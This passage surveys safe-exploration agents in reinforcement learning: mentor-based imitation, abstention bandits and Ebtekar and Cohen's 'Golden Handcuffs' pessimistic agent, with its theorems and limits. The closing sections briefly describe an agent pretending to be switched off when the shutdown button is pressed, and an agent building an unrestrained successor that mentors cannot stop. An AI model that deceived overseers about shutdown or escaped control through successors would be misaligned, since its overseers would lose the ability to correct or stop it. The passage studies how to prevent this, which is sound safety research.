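The agent must know the mentor's policy class, and the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of it. For a million steps and a VC dimension of 2, this approximation may contain up to $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ policies. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

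The guarantee from Plaut and colleagues measures the agent against its mentor, not against the best possible policy. Kosoy's agent and Mentee can both outperform their mentors, but this algorithm doesn't use rewards and is in effect a careful imitator. If the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe, the guarantee allows the agent to do the same. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

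### Abstaining when there is no mentor

A mentor may also be too expensive or not yet available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut replace the mentor with a safe option to do nothing. The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. For each input $x$, it either follows this policy (commits) or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while committing gives $r(x)$, which is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

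The origin represents a completely familiar situation, where committing is better than abstaining, and distance from the origin measures unfamiliarity. The reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Inputs are drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with making the better choice for every input.

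Liaw and Plaut first prove that the agent has to be cautious. If the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, then for some reward function any algorithm that always commits at its first step has infinite expected regret. In the Cauchy distribution, for example, half of the values lie within 1 of the centre, but about one in 1,600 lies beyond 1,000, and one in 1.6 million lies beyond a million. If $r(x) = 1-|x|$, inputs between 1,000 and 10,000 add about as much to the expected loss as inputs between 10,000 and 100,000, and so does each further tenfold range, so the total is infinite. Many standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once, so they fail here however well they behave later.

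Caution doesn't always help, though. Suppose every input in a run of 1,000 steps lies at a distance of 1,000 from the origin, with $L = 1$. The reward for committing might be 1 everywhere, or it might be $1-1{,}000 = -999$ at this distance. An agent that never commits has a regret of 1,000 in the first case, and an agent that commits even once has a regret of at least 999 in the second. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if inputs become this unfamiliar as the run gets longer.

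The algorithm never commits outside a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the origin. It divides this region into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$. In each bin it keeps committing until it is confident that committing loses reward everywhere in the bin, and then it abstains there permanently. For a run of 500,000 steps in one dimension, the region extends about 13 units in each direction and contains about 2,080 bins. With $L = 1$, no commitment inside the region loses much more than 13 units of reward. The agent can tolerate many losses of this size in such a long run, so it commits by default inside the region.

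Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most of order

$$(L+s^{2})\,T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1} \;+\; T\,\Pr\left(\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T\right),$$

where $s^{2}$ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers mistakes inside the trusted region and the second covers missed opportunities outside it. Both grow more slowly than $T$ for any fixed distribution of inputs.

An agent that always abstains has regret of at most $T$, so the bound is informative only when it is below $T$. Ignoring constants, the first term falls below $T$ after about 25 million steps in one dimension and about $10^{390}$ in ten. The second term can also shrink very slowly relative to $T$. About 5 per cent of Cauchy inputs fall outside the trusted region in a run of 500,000 steps, and the share drops below 1 per cent only in runs of more than about $10^{27}$ steps. Designers who know how often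 extreme inputs occur could choose a more suitable radius.

Results in simulations were much better than these figures. Liaw and Plaut used one-dimensional inputs drawn from a normal or Cauchy distribution, in runs of up to 500,000 steps. Committing on an input $x$ gave a constant reward of 1 in one version and $1-|x|$ in the other. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard method that explores without regard to risk.

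The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. Lipschitz UCB1 did well in three, including the one with normally distributed inputs and a reward of $1-|x|$, where extreme inputs were too rare to matter. It did very badly with Cauchy inputs and the same reward, because it kept exploring where a single commitment could be ruinous. This clearly illustrates when caution helps, but the tests satisfied the theorem's assumptions exactly, and the only other cautious agent never acted. Liaw and Plaut looked for another risk-sensitive method to include but found none that allowed a fair comparison.

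The approach also depends on abstaining being safe in every situation. A trading program can decline a trade, but a car in the middle of overtaking can't safely do nothing. No mistake in this model is permanent in the way a trap is. A loss of 1,000 units ruins a run of 1,000 steps but hardly matters in a run of a billion. Liaw and Plaut suggest studying inescapable states in MDPs in future work.

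## Pessimism through an enlarged reward range, 2026

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, published in April 2026, is again designed for general environments, where an agent cannot rely on distances between states. Like the pessimistic agent of 2020, it depends on trusted mentors and avoids causing unprecedented events. The 2020 agent planned for the worst case among its plausible models of the environment, whereas this one maximizes expected reward under a prior that allows for rewards far lower than any it will actually receive.

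### Little to gain and much to lose

The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of the agent's candidate environments give rewards as low as $-L$, a value the designers choose. The agent learns from experience to expect ordinary rewards from familiar behaviour, but it can't rule out all the candidates in which doing something new brings $-L$ forever.

Suppose the agent gets 1/2 at every step and has never pressed a certain button. It is 99.9 per cent sure that pressing the button would bring a reward of 1 forever, and gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to the worst possible reward forever. If the worst reward is 0, pressing is worth 0.999 and the agent presses. If $L = 1{,}000$, pressing is worth

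$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-1{,}000) = -0.001,$$

and the agent leaves the button alone. "Golden handcuffs" is a term for pay so generous that an employee dare not leave, and this agent is in much the same position.

Only the range of the true rewards relative to the prior's range matters, so the designers could instead keep the prior's range at 0 to 1 and squeeze the true rewards into the top of it. Rewards between 0.999 and 1 would have the same effect as $L = 999$.

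The method resembles the dogmatic priors described earlier, which kept an agent on a fixed policy by making the agent nearly certain that leaving meant ruin. Here, even a very small probability of ruin can deter the agent, because the ruin is so much worse.

The agent stops being cautious if it already expects the worst. When every plan has a value of about −500, even a very risky one can look like an improvement. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore let a mentor take over whenever the value the agent expects falls below a fixed level.

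### The algorithm

At each step $t$, the agent follows these rules in order:

- If a mentor is partway through a stretch of control, the mentor continues.
- Otherwise, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, the agent picks a mentor at random, using preset probabilities, and follows that mentor for about $\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$ steps.
- Otherwise, if the highest value the agent can expect under its beliefs, $V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$, is −1 or less, a mentor chooses this one action.
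- Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

The last rule is the optimizing policy, which calculates values as if it will choose every later action itself, with no handovers.

Unlike Mentee, the Golden Handcuffs agent follows its schedule even when it has nothing left to learn. This is wasteful but makes the agent much easier to analyse. The scheduled periods are also long enough for a mentor to finish most manoeuvres, which Mentee's rule did not ensure.

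Mentors remain heavily involved for a long time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent at step one million has a 1 per cent chance at each step of starting a stretch of mentor control, and each stretch lasts about 230 steps. The gap between stretches averages only about 100 steps, so mentors choose roughly 70 per cent of the actions at this point. Their share falls to about 26 per cent after a billion steps and 4 per cent after a trillion.

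### Catching up with the best mentor

Let $\Delta_t$ be the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's at step $t$, or 0 if no mentor would do better:

$$\Delta_t = \max\left\{0,\; \max_i V^{\pi^{h}_i}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^{\mathrm{GH}}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right\}$$

Here $\pi^{h}_i$ is the policy of mentor $i$ and $\pi^{\mathrm{GH}}$ is the agent's. Suppose that the true environment is among the candidates, that the true rewards are never negative, and that each mentor has a probability of at least $q$ of being the one the agent picks for a random stretch. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that

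$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^{2}\right] \le T^{2/3}\left(\frac{\ln T}{4(1-\gamma)} + \frac{4(L+2)^2}{q^2}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)} + 6(L+1)^2\right)$$

plus terms that grow no faster than $T^{1/3}$.

The theorem bounds the sum of the *squared* shortfalls. A shortfall of 0.1 contributes 0.01, so the expected number of steps with a shortfall of at least 0.1 is at most 100 times the bound. The share of such steps therefore goes to zero. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the result as sublinear regret of order $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, but this rate applies to the number of steps at which the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor. The sum of the unsquared shortfalls could be of order $T^{5/6}$, ignoring logarithms, which is still sublinear.

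Both values in $\Delta_t$ start from the history the agent has produced, which is the lenient comparison that Plaut and colleagues criticized. The theorem improves on the earlier guarantees by giving a rate, but it isn't the stricter kind of regret bound that Plaut and colleagues proved for MDPs.

The exponent 2/3 is a compromise over how often to call the mentors. Suppose the agent starts a stretch at step $t$ with probability $t^{-a}$. Ignoring logarithms, stretches then take up about $T^{1-a}$ of the first $T$ steps. The agent may do badly during a stretch if it picked a poor mentor.

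Rarer stretches make the mentors harder to predict. The expected sum of squared errors in the agent's predictions of its own behaviour is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. The probability of a stretch with a given mentor is at least $q\,t^{-a}$, so the agent's error about where that mentor would lead can be larger by a factor of $t^{a}/q$. The sum of these larger errors, once squared, is of order $T^{2a}$. The two terms grow at the same rate when $1-a = 2a$, which gives $a = 1/3$ and a total of order $T^{2/3}$.

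### How often low expectations trigger a handover

The expected number of steps at which the agent's value is −1 or less has a finite limit over its whole lifetime:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of } t \text{ with } V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \le -1\right] \;\le\; \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The value can fall to −1 only if the agent gives a probability of at least $1/L$ to negative rewards, with nearer rewards counting for more. Each time a predicted disaster does not happen, the candidates that predicted it lose weight. The expected sum of these probabilities over the agent's lifetime is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))/(1-\gamma)$, so the expected number of times the value reaches −1 is at most $L\ln(1/w(\mu))/(1-\gamma)$.

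This argument works because discounting makes the near future matter most. Cohen and Hutter had found that an agent's confidence that it will never receive a bad reward can grow more slowly than any computable function. But its confidence about the next few hundred steps usually grows much sooner.

### Stopping complexity

In a general environment the history never repeats, so every moment is new in some respect. The safety theorem therefore requires a measure that distinguishes the first fire in a building from an ordinary day. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) had already defined such a measure in *Universal probability-free prediction*. They called it "time complexity", and later work calls it stopping complexity.

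Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017) explain stopping time complexity in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* using directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the $N$th exit" requires about $\log_2 N$ bits, so it gets longer as the exit gets further away. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" is short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver can't tell which exit is the last until it is too late to take it.

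The stopping complexity of a history, $K_{\mathrm{stop}}(h)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at the end of $h$, without seeing what comes next. A low stopping complexity indicates novelty, because a short description then fits the present moment but no earlier one.

For instance, a short program can halt when a certain red door first opens. A program that halts at the thousandth opening must also contain the number 1,000, which takes about 17 more bits in the coding that Ebtekar and Cohen use. If nothing simple distinguishes step 8,374,291, a program that halts there may have to count steps, and the number alone takes about 32 bits.

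Few moments can be very novel, because a program halts at most once on any history and few programs are short. There are fewer than 1,024 programs shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than 1,024 moments in an agent's whole life can have a stopping complexity below 10. Andreev and colleagues show that a close variant of stopping complexity is, up to a constant, the smallest measure that has this counting property and that a program can approximate from above.

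### The safety theorem

As before, an event $E$ is a set of histories that each end with an action. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that decides whether a history belongs to $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant $C$, which depends on the universal machine but not on the event, such that if

$$L \ge 2^{K+C},$$

the optimizing policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has caused it.

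The proof uses a prior like AIXI's, formulated so that the environment is the output of a universal machine running a program of random bits. Some of these programs have three parts. The first is a fixed header of $b$ bits that specifies how the machine combines the other two. The second generates observations and rewards, as an ordinary environment program does. The third reads the history as it grows, and if it halts, every reward from then on is $-L$.

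Until the third part halts, the program makes the same predictions as its second part alone, so no observation can count against it. Every ordinary candidate has companions of this kind, in at least the same proportion. Whatever the agent has seen, it must therefore give a probability of at least $2^{-b-K_{\mathrm{stop}}(h)}$ to the possibility that the worst reward begins now and lasts forever. All other possibilities are worth at most 1, so

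$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h) \;\le\; 1 - (L+1)\,2^{-b-K_{\mathrm{stop}}(h)}.$$

Suppose the header takes 10 bits and a 9-bit program halts at the present moment. The probability of disaster is then at least $2^{-19}$, or about one in 524,000. With $L = 2^{20}$, this possibility alone lowers the agent's value from 1 to just below −1, and a mentor takes over.

The same inequality applies just after the agent has chosen an action. If the optimizing policy's best action were the first to cause a simple event $E$, a short program could halt right after that action, so the action's value would be below −1. The agent's value before it acts is the value of its best action, so the agent's value would already have been below −1, and it would have handed control to a mentor.

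The theorem has no probability of failure, and it also restricts the optimizing policy after the first occurrence. The policy can cause the $n$th occurrence of $E$ only if

$$n\,\log_2^{2}(n+1) \;>\; L\,2^{-K-C}.$$

If $L$ is 1,024 times the minimum, this first holds at $n = 38$, so the first 37 occurrences must all come from a mentor's actions. A mentor who presses the red button by mistake therefore doesn't immediately make the button available to the agent. A more pessimistic 2020 agent could also have this protection, since "the second press" is itself an event, but Ebtekar and Cohen's formula shows how the protection weakens with repetition.

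If the mentors are short programs, "an action that no mentor would ever take" is a simple event, and a large enough $L$ prevents the agent from ever taking such an action. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with the main result of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which limited an agent to what its human models might do. The new version is of little use with human mentors, because a program that reproduces a surgeon's choices would be enormously long, and the required $L$ grows exponentially with the program's length.

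### The price of a larger $L$

Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the required $L$ and the bound on the number of handovers that low expectations trigger. The performance bound grows faster because it contains $L^2$, and it is informative only when it is below $T$, the largest possible sum of squared shortfalls. The table assumes one mentor, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ on the true environment.

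| $K+C$ (bits) | Smallest $L$ | Bound on handovers from low value (steps) | Run length beyond which the performance bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7 million | $3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 20 | 1 million | 7 billion | $3 \times 10^{43}$ |
| 40 | $10^{12}$ | $8 \times 10^{15}$ | $4 \times 10^{79}$ |
| 100 | $10^{30}$ | $9 \times 10^{33}$ | $9 \times 10^{187}$ |

An agent that takes one action per second would need about 230 years to take 7 billion steps. An agent that takes a million actions per second would need two hours, but no human mentor could keep up with it. These are upper limits, and the agent may need far fewer handovers in practice. But a catastrophe that takes only 20 bits to describe, including $C$, would be remarkably simple. $C$ alone might exceed 20 bits, because it has to cover the header that combines the two programs.

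### Comparison with the 2020 agent

The new agent is simpler because it needs only one expected value, one threshold and a timetable. Unlike the 2020 agent, it can learn from several mentors, and its performance guarantee includes a rate.

The safety bound is tighter as well. Suppose an event costs 20 bits and the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$. For a 99 per cent guarantee, the 2020 theorem requires

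$$1-\beta \;\le\; 0.01 \times 2^{-20} \times 2^{-100} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-39}.$$

The new theorem requires an $L$ of about a million, regardless of the true environment's weight. That weight still affects the number of handovers, but only through its logarithm, about 69 here. The 2020 theorem can fail if the true environment loses too much weight. The new proof avoids this because every candidate has disastrous companions, so the companions' combined share of the agent's beliefs stays high enough whichever candidates gain or lose weight.

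When harm is delayed, $K$ can again depend on the complexity of the environment, because a program that predicts the harm may have to simulate the true environment. In this example, that could add about 100 bits to $K$, and $L$ would then have to be about $10^{36}$. A smaller $L$ could be enough if dangerous actions had some simpler sign, such as the smell of gas.

### Limits of the design

No computer can run the agent, because its prior covers every environment a program can simulate, with no limit on running time. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the 2020 paper shows how to restrict the environments in the prior so that the agent guards only against events a program can recognize quickly, but the restricted agent would still be very slow. They see some hope in evidence that neural networks succeed partly because they approximate this kind of prior, so engineers might be able to adapt existing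 training methods.

That hope needs testing, because the agent's safety in the example above depends on it assigning a probability of at least one in 524,000 to a disaster of a kind that has never happened. A network could predict ordinary events extremely well and still assign that disaster a probability of one in a billion, and then an $L$ of a million would have almost no effect. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, and say experiments will have to show whether any setting of $L$ gives acceptable safety and performance in real tasks.

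Like the 2020 agent, this one avoids good novelties. If it learned chess from club players, "the first win against a grandmaster" would be a fairly simple event, and with a large enough $L$ the agent would rather draw. Its performance theorem guarantees only that it will match its best mentor. It may do better in ways that involve no simple, unprecedented event, but Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it cannot be the first to reach an outcome that requires more skill than its mentors have. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that these are safe.

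Safety depends on the mentors, who again may have to take over in situations they didn't create, including those left by another mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen leave open how often people can expect mentors to remain safe in these conditions.

When something simple and terrible happens, whoever caused it, a large enough $L$ ensures that a mentor gets control at once and can switch the agent off. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with a shutdown button. An agent designed to plan as if the button will never work has no reason to guard it, but may learn that people expect it to stop when they press the button, and pretend to be off. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because the handover depends on its internal value estimate, so nobody has to notice the problem and press a button.

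Handing control to a mentor achieves little if the agent has already built a successor without the handcuffs, because the mentor may be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem covers this case if building such a successor is a simple event that no mentor has caused. But mentors who write software may launch new programs every day. An unrestrained successor could then be one of thousands of programs, with no short description that distinguishes it, so the theorem might not apply.
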